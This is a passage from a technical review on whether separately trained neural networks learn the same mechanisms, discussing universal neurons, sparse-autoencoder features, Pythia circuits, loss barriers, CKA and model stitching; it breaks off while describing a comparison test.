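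So greater size changed the point at which the split appeared but did not remove it. This fits the results on HANS, where the smallest models all failed and larger ones varied. Runs seem to differ most when a model can only just learn a skill, so we cannot tell from a model's size alone how much its seed matters. The evidence from Qwen is limited, though, because the 80 runs shared nearly all their pretrained weights and the split was mainly about answering in the right format, not about knowledge of the subject.

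### Neurons that recur

Models that behave alike might still have few parts in common. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for matching neurons in five language models trained from different random seeds. They recorded every neuron's activity over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four models and averaged the four correlations.

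Some correlation would appear by chance among so many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other models, and subtracted the result. They called a neuron *universal* if its correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) in the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 passed, compared with 4.2% in the smaller version.

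The universal neurons usually had clear roles. Some responded to a particular letter, others to medical text, and one made the model less likely to predict a year. These neurons also tended to have large weights and to activate rarely. A neuron's best match was usually at a similar depth in the other model.

The exact percentage means little because the threshold is arbitrary. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on the smaller models. Three quarters of the way through training, 11.3% of neurons passed at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. More than 80% of the universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints.

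Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions far more than switching off all the others. If so, the predictions depend mainly on the neurons that the models share. That would be remarkable, because the other neurons make up about 94% of the total. The study is small and most of the effect came from the first layer, so the finding needs replication before anyone relies on it.

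### Features that depend on the measuring tool

Two models with few matching neurons might still represent the same information, spread over different combinations of neurons. Researchers often look for such combinations with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary.

The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used different seeds to train autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. If a researcher compared two language models this way and found a 30% overlap, the mismatch could therefore come entirely from the autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose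 conclude that such features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but not a complete list of the features the model uses. Some types of autoencoder were more stable across seeds than others.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the loss is less serious than it appears from the percentage. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct a model's activations and predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text, but together they occupied nearly the same low-dimensional part of the activation space for every seed.

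The autoencoders seem to find the same region but describe it with different axes. Similarly, in the linear networks discussed earlier, a matrix Q could mix the hidden units without changing the output. If the regions are the same, counting matched features would exaggerate how much two descriptions differ. Comparing whole regions avoids this problem but cannot show whether two models use the region in the same way.

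### Circuits that replace their parts

The strongest evidence for stability at the algorithmic level comes from the Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same text. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied how these models complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer should be Mary, the name that appears only once.

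In the 160-million-parameter model, the circuit works in three steps:

1. Some attention heads detect that John has appeared before.
2. Other heads use this information to steer attention away from John.
3. *Name-mover* heads attend to Mary and copy that name to the output, while *copy-suppression* heads make the repeated name less likely.

The heads that do these jobs change during training. One head became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, but the model could still do the task. On a related task that involves continuing a sequence, one head lost its role near the end of training as another took it over.

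To check whether the algorithm itself changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step. Once the circuit had formed, these measurements stayed roughly constant, mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. The same steps appeared in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, though the smallest of these models lacked one type of head that the others used to detect repeated names.

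These results show that the parts can change while the algorithm stays the same. But Tigges and colleagues started with the algorithm found at the end of training and then looked for it at other stages of training and in models of other sizes, so their measurements could miss additional ways the models reach the answer. They also caution that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. They did not compare different seeds of the same model.

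Outside the Pythia family, the similarity is weaker. Copy-suppression heads help the Pythia models choose the right name, but earlier work found that they hurt performance on the same task in GPT-2. Sun and Toneva compared the two families with a score that approaches 1 when their test cannot distinguish two models' mechanisms. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. A model can therefore resemble a much larger or smaller model from its own family more than it resembles a model of similar size from another family. The comparison does not show why, because the families differ in both architecture and training data.

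### What varies, and how few runs there are

Individual neurons, answers to particular questions and behaviour on unfamiliar data vary most across repeated runs. Average accuracy on familiar data and the order in which broad abilities develop are much more stable. The algorithm a model uses for a simple task also seems stable within a model family, but researchers have tested this mainly across training time and model size.

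Evidence on how random seeds affect models comes mostly from small models. Besides their own 50 runs, van der Wal and colleagues list 25 runs of BERT, ten of GPT-2 at two sizes, and ten of a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The checkpoints from the Llama runs are not public, so outside researchers cannot look for differences inside them. The original Pythia family extends to 12 billion parameters but has only one run at each size, so nobody can tell from it which parts of a model's mechanism would recur with another seed.

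## Loss barriers and mechanistically distinct basins

Researchers can compare two trained networks by averaging their weights and checking whether the resulting network still does the task. If it fails, the two original networks may have been doing the task in different ways. This test is cruder than probing or patching, but researchers can use it without first deciding what to look for inside the networks.

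### Measuring a barrier

Take two networks with the same architecture and weights θ₁ and θ₂. For each number α between 0 and 1, the weights αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂ define a network on the straight line between them. The *loss barrier* is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the same mix of the two original losses:

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

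In practice, researchers measure the loss at a few points, such as every tenth of the way. Two networks with no noticeable barrier are *linearly mode-connected*. A *basin* is a region of low loss separated from other such regions by barriers.

The restriction to straight lines is important because curved paths are easy to find. In 2018, two groups led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler showed that paths of nearly constant loss generally join trained networks. One method bends the line towards a third set of weights, θ₁₂:

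θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

Training then adjusts θ₁₂ until the loss is low at random points along the curve. In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues instead used straight lines to study networks from which they had removed many of the weights. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) recount in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that these networks performed as well as the full ones only when runs with different seeds were linearly connected.

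A barrier can also separate two networks that compute exactly the same function. Let f(x) = abx, with target x. The weights (a, b) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both match the target for every input. Their midpoint is (0, 0), which outputs zero for every input, so the squared error at x = 1 rises from 0 to 1. A curved path cannot avoid this barrier, because a has to pass through zero on its way from 1 to −1, and the output is zero there too.

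One spare unit is enough to open a curved path. With f(x) = a₁b₁x + a₂b₂x, the following steps keep the loss at zero throughout:

1. Start with (a₁, b₁) = (1, 1) and (a₂, b₂) = (0, 0).
2. Raise a₂ to 1, which has no effect while b₂ is 0.
3. Lower b₁ to 0 and raise b₂ to 1 at the same rate, so that the second unit takes over.
4. Move a₁ from 1 to −1, which has no effect while b₁ is 0.
5. Lower b₁ to −1 and b₂ to 0 at the same rate, so that the first unit takes over again.
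6. Lower a₂ to 0.

The straight line between the same two endpoints still has a barrier. But negating a₁ and b₁ together in one network leaves its function unchanged and makes its weights identical to the other's. A barrier between raw weights is therefore not evidence of different mechanisms until someone has ruled out symmetries like this one.

### Matching the units first

In larger networks, the loss barrier between two solutions usually comes from the order of the hidden units. Two runs may learn the same features but assign them to different units, so averaging the weights mixes units that do unrelated things. In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that any two solutions that ordinary training finds lie in the same basin once the units of one network are suitably reordered.

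Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022) tested the conjecture directly in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*. They ran two trained networks on the same data and recorded how strongly each unit responded to each example. For every layer, they computed the similarity between each unit in one network and each unit in the other, then used a standard algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. They reordered the first network's units to match the second's and measured the barrier again.

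In fully connected networks, where every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer, matching greatly reduced the barrier, and in wide enough networks the barrier disappeared. Matched networks had something in common even before training. When Benzing and colleagues applied the same reordering to the random starting weights and averaged them, the resulting untrained network classified images well above chance.

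The conjecture held less well for narrow networks and, in most settings, for convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images and apply the same small filters across the whole picture. A barrier remained between these networks, and higher learning rates made it larger for the convolutional ones. Benzing and colleagues suggest that training at these rates finds genuinely different solutions, but they cannot rule out a better matching, since there are too many orderings to try them all. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues used a similar method in *Git Re-Basin*, also from 2022, and found that the barrier between image classifiers shrank as the networks grew wider. They also constructed a small network on artificial data for which the conjecture fails.

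### Units that cannot trade places

Another approach is to design the network so that its units are not interchangeable, for example by holding a different subset of weights constant in each unit. Swapping two units then changes the function, so reordering is no longer an exact symmetry. If unit order were the only cause of loss barriers, separately trained networks should now be linearly connected without first matching their units.

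Bürgin and colleagues found that this depends on the values of the fixed weights. When they fixed the weights at zero, the barriers stayed high, and matching the units still lowered them about as much as in ordinary networks. When they fixed the weights at large random values, fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits were linearly connected without matching. The barriers between convolutional networks also fell, but less completely.

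Their explanation concerns *neuron identifiability*, the tendency of independent runs to assign the same feature to the same unit. Two units with different fixed weights may both be able to compute a feature, but one may need much larger trainable weights to do it. Training tends to favour small weights, so every run makes the same assignment when the difference in required weight size is large, but the assignment depends on the random initialization when the difference is small.

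The data determine how large the difference can be. If the inputs vary in only k directions, only the distances between the units' fixed weights along those directions matter. For m units with random fixed weights, the smallest gap that Bürgin and colleagues can guarantee shrinks in proportion to m^(−2/k). Doubling m halves this gap when k = 2 but reduces it by only about 4% when k = 32. They tested the prediction on networks with 64 hidden units and large fixed weights. Halfway between two trained networks, accuracy fell by 46.4 percentage points for data with two directions of variation, 15.7 points for eight and 6.1 points for 32. Each figure is an average over only two pairs of networks.

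These results weaken the case for treating a raw loss barrier as evidence of different mechanisms, even in an architecture with no exact symmetries. Two units may be nearly interchangeable on the inputs they actually receive, and they can then swap roles between training runs.

### Language models that fall into groups

Copies fine-tuned from one pretrained network start with their units in the same order, so their barriers are easier to interpret. Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues found in 2020 that image classifiers fine-tuned this way are linearly connected, but Juneja and colleagues later found that text classifiers often are not.

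They started with the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. They fine-tuned another 100 copies to judge whether two questions are duplicates, and 48 to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. For each pair of models on a task, they measured the *convexity gap*, the largest barrier on any part of the line between the two. This catches bumps that the ordinary barrier misses. If the loss along a line runs 1.0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 1.0, the ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds its value at the ends. The convexity gap is 0.4 because the loss rises by that much between the two low points.

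Juneja and colleagues then sorted the models into two groups using only the convexity gaps on familiar data. Models within a group were well connected, while large barriers separated the groups. The table shows each group's average score on familiar data and on a diagnostic set that exposes shortcuts or contains unfamiliar constructions. The scores are accuracy for the first task, F1 (which combines missed cases and false alarms) for the second, and correlation with the correct labels for the third.

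| Task | Familiar data, larger group | Familiar data, smaller group | Diagnostic set, larger group | Diagnostic set, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implication | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Duplicate questions | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Grammaticality | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The implication task gives the clearest result. Its diagnostic set contains HANS pairs in which the two sentences share all their words but the first does not imply the second. The 12 models in the smaller group mostly failed on these pairs, as if they ignored word order. The larger group did better but tended more to accept any complete clause from the first sentence, for example inferring "The doctor slept" from "If the doctor slept, the lawyer left". Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger group is sensitive to grammatical structure and the smaller one is not. The smaller group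 probably avoids the second error only because it never learned the grammar needed to make it.

The groups also persisted during training. Among the models for duplicate questions, those near the boundary could drift into the larger group, but those near the centre of either group moved further in, so longer training would probably not have moved most of the shortcut models into the other basin. The width of a model's minimum was a poor predictor of its score on HANS.

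The other two tasks provide weaker support. On grammaticality, the smaller group is a single model, although it outperformed the other 47 on unfamiliar constructions. On duplicate questions, the groups' averages differ by seven standard deviations on familiar data but only 2.4 on the diagnostic set, so the split may reflect overall quality as much as strategy. Simple distance between the models' weights also predicted their behaviour on HANS well, so the barriers themselves may not be what matters.

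The grouping also depends on the pretrained model and the training procedure. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, produced barriers of similar size but no clear groups. BERT's clear groups disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the final classifier before the rest of the network.

### Planting a shortcut

In these experiments, researchers had to infer each model's strategy from its mistakes. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) planted the alternative strategies themselves and explicitly defined mechanistic similarity.

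They assume that independent factors, such as an object's shape and its background, generate each image. An *intervention* on a factor sets it to a random value and leaves the others alone. A network is *invariant* to the intervention if its average loss does not change:

L(original data) = average of L(data with factor i set to α), over all values α

Two networks are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to the same interventions. A classifier that ignores the background and one that relies on it are therefore dissimilar, even if they score equally well on ordinary photographs.

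This definition covers which features of the input a network uses, but not the steps it takes from input to output. Two networks that compute the same function are therefore always similar in this sense, however different their hidden layers are. The recurrent network and the feed-forward chain that gave the same output after two updates would count as having the same mechanism.

Lubana and colleagues created dissimilar networks by training one on CIFAR-10 photographs with a small added box and another on photographs without it. The box's position depended on the photograph's class, and networks readily learn to classify such images from the box alone. The researchers then tested both networks on images in which they had moved the box at random or replaced the photograph behind it. They repeated the experiment with two other artificial cues.

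Curved paths of low loss connected the two kinds of network, but straight paths did not, even after the units were matched. A curved path is to be expected, because Lubana and colleagues derive from earlier theorems that one always exists between two minimisers if the network has enough spare units, whatever attributes each network relies on. For one class of smooth activation functions, one extra unit per layer is enough, as in the example with a₂ and b₂. Such a path keeps the loss low only on the data used to find it, and performance on images with the box moved or removed changed along the path.

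"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" conjectures that if a loss barrier between two networks remains after accounting for the architecture's symmetries, the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. The abstract presents this as demonstrated, but the paper proves it only for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data.

Fine-tuning experiments support the link between loss barriers and differences in mechanism in more realistic settings. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images with boxes, then fine-tuned them on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box when one was present. With a large learning rate, a loss barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned one ignored the box. A network can therefore perform well on clean data and still keep its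 old shortcut.

### Creating a barrier on purpose

If crossing a barrier changes a network's mechanism, training could aim for a barrier. Lubana and colleagues built a fine-tuning method on this idea, using 2,500 images without the cue. It minimises

L_clean(θ) + |1 − L_cue(θ_α)| + D/K

The first term is the loss on the clean images. The second term pushes the loss on images with the cue towards 1 at θ_α, a random point on the line between the new weights and the original ones. The third term encourages the network to ignore the cue. In this term, D measures how far the network's average internal representation of each class shifts when the cue is present, and K is the number of classes.

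The table shows percent accuracy for networks whose original training data contained the cue in 70% of images. In the last column, the correct answer is the class the cue indicates, so a high score means the network follows the cue and ignores the photograph.

| Dataset and fine-tuning method | No cue | Cue randomised | Photograph replaced, cue kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 75.8 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
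| CIFAR-10, full method | 73.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-10, without the barrier term | 75.9 | 72.1 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-10, without the third term | 72.9 | 71.3 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 40.3 | 12.3 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100, full method | 38.5 | 34.7 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-100, without the barrier term | 40.2 | 13.7 | 88.9 |
| CIFAR-100, without the third term | 35.7 | 26.0 | 25.5 |

On CIFAR-100, the barrier term was essential, because without it the network relied on the cue about as much as after ordinary fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, either term alone removed most of the reliance, so that result is weaker evidence that barriers matter.

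A barrier also does not determine which mechanism replaces the old one. On a third dataset, where the cue was a second picture beside the first, networks trained without the third term sometimes learned to avoid the answer the cue indicated. One such network had crossed a barrier but still depended on the cue, scoring 71.3% without it and 20.1% with it.

### Does a barrier show different mechanisms?

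Barriers between networks with different mechanisms are only indirect evidence for the conjecture, because they support its converse. Testing the conjecture itself requires networks that rely on the same attributes, which should have no barrier between them after matching. The networks that Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned at low learning rates pass this test, but gentle fine-tuning may have left their weights close to the original ones. Independently trained networks would be a harder test. Benzing and colleagues found barriers between independently trained convolutional networks, but did not check whether these networks relied on the same attributes. If they did, and no better matching would remove the barriers, these networks are counterexamples to the conjecture.

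Taken literally, the conjecture fails for some networks with spare units. Suppose the target is tanh(x) and each network has two hidden units:

- Network P computes 1 × tanh(x) + 0 × tanh(5x).
- Network Q computes 0.5 × tanh(x) + 0.5 × tanh(x).

Both are correct on every input, so they are mechanistically similar by definition. Their midpoint computes 0.75 × tanh(x) + 0.25 × tanh(3x), which gives 0.82 at x = 1 instead of 0.76. No reordering or sign flip removes the error. Someone who knew about the idle unit in P could remove the barrier by resetting the unit's incoming weight to 1, but a method that only matches units would not make this change.

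Lubana and colleagues limit their claim to networks that training finds. Rescaling a unit in a ReLU network can also create a barrier, but they set this symmetry aside on similar grounds, arguing that training rarely reaches the lopsided solutions that result. Whether training also avoids pairs like P and Q depends on how it uses spare units.

A barrier that remains after careful matching is therefore a reason to look for a difference in mechanism, but does not establish one. For example, the BERT models that judged implication fell into groups separated by barriers, and the diagnostic sentences then showed what the groups did differently.

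### Does the absence of a barrier show the same mechanism?

The opposite inference, from no loss barrier to the same mechanism, is weaker. In the earlier model with two weights, trained only on pairs of equal numbers, the training loss is zero all the way from (1, 0), which copies the first number, to (0, 1), which copies the second. Yet these two settings give different answers on unequal pairs.

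Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such cases. In their simplified setting, two different mechanisms can be linearly connected if the attributes they use are about equally complex. A shortcut that is much simpler than the intended rule, like the box in the photographs, is more likely to produce a barrier. The test may therefore miss differences between two equally simple shortcuts.

A barrier can also be absent because the networks' outputs change almost linearly as the weights move from one network's to the other's. When the fixed weights in Bürgin and colleagues' networks are much larger than the trainable ones, each layer's output is almost linear in the trainable weights. If the same holds for the whole network, averaging two networks' weights gives nearly the average of their outputs. With a loss such as cross-entropy, averaging the outputs (before they become probabilities) never gives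 a loss above the average of the two original losses, so there can be almost no barrier, whatever each network has learned.

Even among the BERT models, those in the same group still differed considerably in behaviour. Accuracy on the word-overlap pairs had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points within the larger group, and models near that group's boundary behaved somewhat more like those in the other group.

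A stricter test also measures the loss along the line on altered inputs, such as images with randomised backgrounds. Lubana and colleagues call two networks *mechanistically connected* along a path if the loss stays low on every such dataset. This test would distinguish the two models that copy different numbers, because their outputs differ on unequal pairs. But the researcher must choose which attributes to alter, and the test can detect only differences that involve those attributes.

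## Representational similarity and model stitching

Averaging weights works only for networks with the same architecture, but researchers can compare a wider range of networks through their activations. They can calculate how similar two hidden layers are, or connect the first half of one network to the second half of another and check whether the hybrid still does the task. Neither method requires them to first know what the networks are doing, but this also makes the results harder to interpret.

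The two small networks that compute x₁ + x₂ are a convenient test case because we know exactly how they work. Network A's hidden layer holds x₁ and x₂ separately, while network B's holds only their sum.

### Scoring the similarity of two layers

Comparing layers unit by unit can mislead, since two networks may order their units differently or have different numbers of them. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) instead measures how similar pairs of examples are within each network. Take the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3). In network A, the dot product of their hidden activations is 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6, while each input's dot product with itself is 10. In network B, all of these products are 16, because the hidden layer holds 4 for both inputs. Computing the dot products for every pair of examples gives a table of similarities for each network,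 and the method compares the two tables.

The resulting index is called *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). Let X hold one network's activations, with a row for each example and a column for each unit, and let Y hold the other network's activations on the same examples. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

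If x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance 1, covariances can replace the matrix products, because the number of examples cancels:

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ has a covariance of 1 with x₁ and 1 with x₂, so the numerator is 1² + 1² = 2.
2. Network A's two units each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, which gives √(1² + 1²) = √2.
3. Network B's single unit has variance 2, which gives 2.

CKA = 2/(√2 × 2) ≈ 0.71

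So two networks with the same output for every input can have a CKA well below 1. Here the low score reflects a real difference, since network B has discarded x₁ − x₂. But the same score can occur when no information is lost. Suppose network A′ multiplies x₂ by 10 in its hidden layer and divides that unit's outgoing weight by 10. It computes the same sum as network A from the same information, but the CKA between them is 101/(√2 × √10,001), which is also 0.71.

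Other indices give different results for the same networks. *Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds combinations of units in one layer that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations in the other. Linear regression measures how much of one layer's variance the other layer can predict.

| Index | Networks A and B | Networks A and A′ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 1 | 1 |
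| Regression, predicting A from the other network | 0.5 | 1 |
| Regression, predicting the other network from A | 1 | 1 |

CKA is unchanged by rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling of a layer's activations. CCA is unchanged by every invertible linear transformation, including the matrices Q that mix the hidden units of a linear network without changing its output. Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons against using an index with this broader invariance. First, they prove that such an index cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many independent units as there are examples. Second, networks trained from different seeds tend to agree on the directions in which their activations vary most, and an index that ignores the scale of individual directions treats these like any others. In their experiments, CKA reliably matched corresponding layers of networks trained from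 different starting weights, while CCA did not.

### What the scores miss

Because CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance, it can miss the loss of a small but essential signal. Suppose a network adds x₁ and x₂ using a hidden layer that holds 10x₁ and x₂, with output weights of 0.1 and 1. Deleting the second hidden unit leaves a layer whose CKA with the original is 0.99995, but the network now outputs only x₁.

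CKA can also understate similarity. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, point out that adding 1,000 units of random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with the original, even though later layers can give the noise zero weight. If the noise units have variance 1, the CKA between network A and its padded copy is √(2/1,002), or about 0.04. They also object that shuffling the positions of pixels destroys the spatial structure of an image but leaves CKA unchanged, and that nobody can say what the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and one of 0.9 means in practice.

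Braun and colleagues cite an early critique of these indices, published by Frances Ding and colleagues in 2021, as evidence that results depend on the index. MohammadReza Davari and colleagues studied CKA's reliability in 2023. Architecture also affects the scores. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks on three tasks, and both CKA and a variant of CCA grouped the networks by unit type.

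### When function and representation agree

A better index would not solve the whole problem, because hidden layers can be very different in networks that compute the same function and identical in networks that compute different ones. If network A's output weights change from (1, 1) to (1, −1), it computes x₁ − x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂, but its hidden layer stays the same, so the CKA between the old and new hidden layers is 1.

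Braun and colleagues started with linear networks that solved a task perfectly and took random walks through the space of optimal weights, so the hidden layer could change while the output on the training data stayed the same. To compare the networks, they correlated their tables of similarities between examples, a method common in neuroscience. For solutions that left the hidden layer free to vary, the correlation rose and fell unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function.

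The correlation became stable when each network also minimised either the sum of all squared weights or the sum of the squared hidden activations and output weights. Minimising either quantity fixes the hidden layer up to rotation and reflection. For example, if networks A and B both had the smallest possible weights, both hidden layers would carry only the sum and their CKA would be 1. When the two networks minimised different quantities, the correlation was still stable but was imperfect even for the same function, because minimising different quantities generally leads to different hidden layers.

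Linear regression was also an unreliable way to tell whether networks computed the same function. How well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on the kinds of solution the networks had. A hidden layer that keeps irrelevant information can predict many others, just as network A can predict the hidden layer of any linear network with the same two inputs, whatever that network computes.

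High similarity between trained networks may therefore come from a shared tendency toward small weights as well as a shared task. Braun and colleagues call this tendency an inductive bias and warn against assuming that similar functions and similar representations go together unless there is a specific reason to.

### Joining two networks

*Model stitching* tests whether one network can use another's hidden layer. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced it in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). The procedure has four steps:

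1. Take the early layers of one trained network, the *sender*, and the late layers of another, the *receiver*, and freeze their weights.
2. Insert a small trainable layer, the *stitch*, between them.
3. Train only the stitch, usually on the original task.
4. Measure the hybrid's performance on test data and compare it with the receiver's own.

In symbols, the stitching penalty is

min over s of L(R_late ∘ s ∘ S_early) − L(R)

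where S_early is the sender's early part, R_late the receiver's late part, R the whole receiver and s the stitch. A penalty of zero or less means that the sender's early layers serve the receiver at least as well as its own.

The stitch has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. For convolutional networks, Bansal and colleagues used a layer that forms linear combinations of the features at each image position but cannot mix positions. As a check, they stitched an untrained random network into a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the stitch was not performing the task by itself. When they instead retrained all the receiver's late layers, the results could be similar for a trained sender and a random one.

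In the example, stitching succeeds perfectly in both directions. With network A as the sender, the stitch adds the two hidden values and passes the sum to network B's output. With network B as the sender, the stitch splits the sum h into (h/2, h/2), and network A's output layer adds the halves. For both (3, 1) and (1, 3), that layer receives (2, 2). Network A's output is still correct because it depends only on the sum, even though the stitch does not recover the original numbers.

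Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether successful networks are alike inside. They trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, using several architectures, and joined each pair at successive layers. The error rose by at most about 3 percentage points. Networks trained on ImageNet with labels could also use layers from networks trained without labels, with an increase in error of up to 5 points. In a smaller version of this comparison on CIFAR-10, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the increase in error from stitching never exceeded 3 points.

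Stitching can also show that one layer is more useful than another, which CKA cannot do because its score is the same in both directions. When Bansal and colleagues stitched early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images into one trained on 10,000, the combined network outperformed the one trained on 10,000. Early layers were also fairly general, since the first half of a network trained only to tell animals from objects could replace the first half of a ten-class classifier with little loss in performance.

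*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows how kernel alignment, which CKA measures, can bound the error after stitching. But stitching can succeed perfectly even when alignment is well below 1, as it does for networks A and B.

### Stitching networks that use different information

Bansal and colleagues took successful stitching to mean that two networks have essentially equivalent internal representations. Hernandez and colleagues gave an early reason to doubt this in *Model Stitching* (2022), where they found that a hybrid could be accurate even when late layers of one network fed into much earlier layers of another. They still considered the method meaningful, because representations that serve similar purposes must in some sense hold similar information.

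In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested that assumption with networks trained to use different cues. They gave each class of handwritten digit its own background colour, so either shape or colour was enough to classify an image. They trained some networks on images where only the shape predicted the label, and others on images where only the colour did. All the networks scored above 98% on the original coloured digits.

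Smith and colleagues could stitch each of the colour networks into a network that classified by shape. At each of the five points they tried, the hybrid was more accurate than the receiver alone. Networks that follow different rules would therefore have counted as compatible under stitching.

A colour network might still carry information about shape without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour with no digits in them, and stitched it into a receiver trained on greyscale digits. This time they also used plain patches to train and test the stitch. The receiver scored 99.0% on its own digits, and the hybrid scored 100% on the patches at every layer.

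Stitching did not even require a sender. Smith and colleagues picked ten random vectors, one for each class, and used 6,000 noisy copies of each in place of a sender's activations. These also worked well with the digit network.

This seems to happen because the classes form well-separated clusters. If ten cluster centres are linearly independent, some linear map sends them to any ten chosen points. The stitch can therefore send the cluster for red to a point that the receiver classifies as 0, the cluster for green to a point that it classifies as 1, and so on. Smith and colleagues used a stitch that is more restricted than a general linear map, but it was flexible enough to do this. When they increased the noise so that the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell. They also stitched a network to itself and trained the stitch to shift every label by one, so that the hybrid classified each 0 as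 a 1. This worked best at later layers.

An untrained sender probably fails because its layers do not separate the classes. Bansal and colleagues' check therefore rules out a stitch that learns the whole task from scratch, but the stitch could still be merely matching up the two networks' class clusters.

Results on larger networks were more mixed. The table gives percent accuracy for hybrids joined before the first block of layers, before the third block and before the final classification layer. "Stylised" refers to a network trained on images with textures altered to make it rely more on shape.

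| Sender and receiver | First block | Third block | Final layer | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into stylised | 58.4 | 61.5 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylised into ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet (ten classes) into birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 76.1 |

In the birdsong test, the stitch learned to pair each class of photograph with a bird species that one network had learned to recognise from recordings. The two networks are unlikely to have learned the same things about the world.

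Stitching worked better near the output, where classes are usually easier to separate. Success at an early layer may be stronger evidence that two networks share features, but the digit experiments succeeded at every layer. Smith and colleagues ran each of the larger tests only once, for 20 passes through the data, and suspect that longer training might have made some early stitches work. A stitch can therefore fail even when a suitable map exists, because training may not find it.

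The experiments with plain patches and noise depart from normal practice, because the stitch learned a task that the receiver was never trained on. The first experiment followed the normal procedure but did not rule out that information about shape leaked through. Together, the three experiments make a strong case that a successful stitch shows only that the sender's activations contain enough information for the task and that a simple map can convert it into a form the receiver can use. The two networks may have extracted that information from different parts of the input.

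### Stricter ways to train the stitch

Part of the problem is that the stitch only has to produce the right final answer. *Direct matching* instead trains the stitch to reproduce the receiving network's activations at the point where the networks join. In the example, a stitch from network A to network B can do this exactly, but a stitch from B to A leaves half the variance in A's activations unexplained. Direct matching would therefore show that network B lacks some of the information in network A.

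*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that direct matching can be too strict, because it also penalises differences that the receiver's later layers ignore. As a compromise, it proposes training the hybrid to imitate the receiver's activity from the stitch up to the layer before the output. The paper also argues that Smith and colleagues got their results because ordinary stitching does not account for which changes to the input each network ignores. For instance, a network that classifies by shape ignores a change of background colour, whereas one that classifies by colour does not.

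### Comparing whole families of networks

A different approach is to ask how much two networks' hidden layers would vary if their algorithms stayed the same. Sun and Toneva built their *Congruity* test, which they had used to compare GPT-2 with Pythia, on this idea. If two networks use the same algorithm, one should be no easier to tell apart from the other than from a variant of itself. The test repeats these steps n times:

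1. Create variants of each network by altering components that do not affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Check whether the first network's activations are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the second network. If so, add 1 to the total s.
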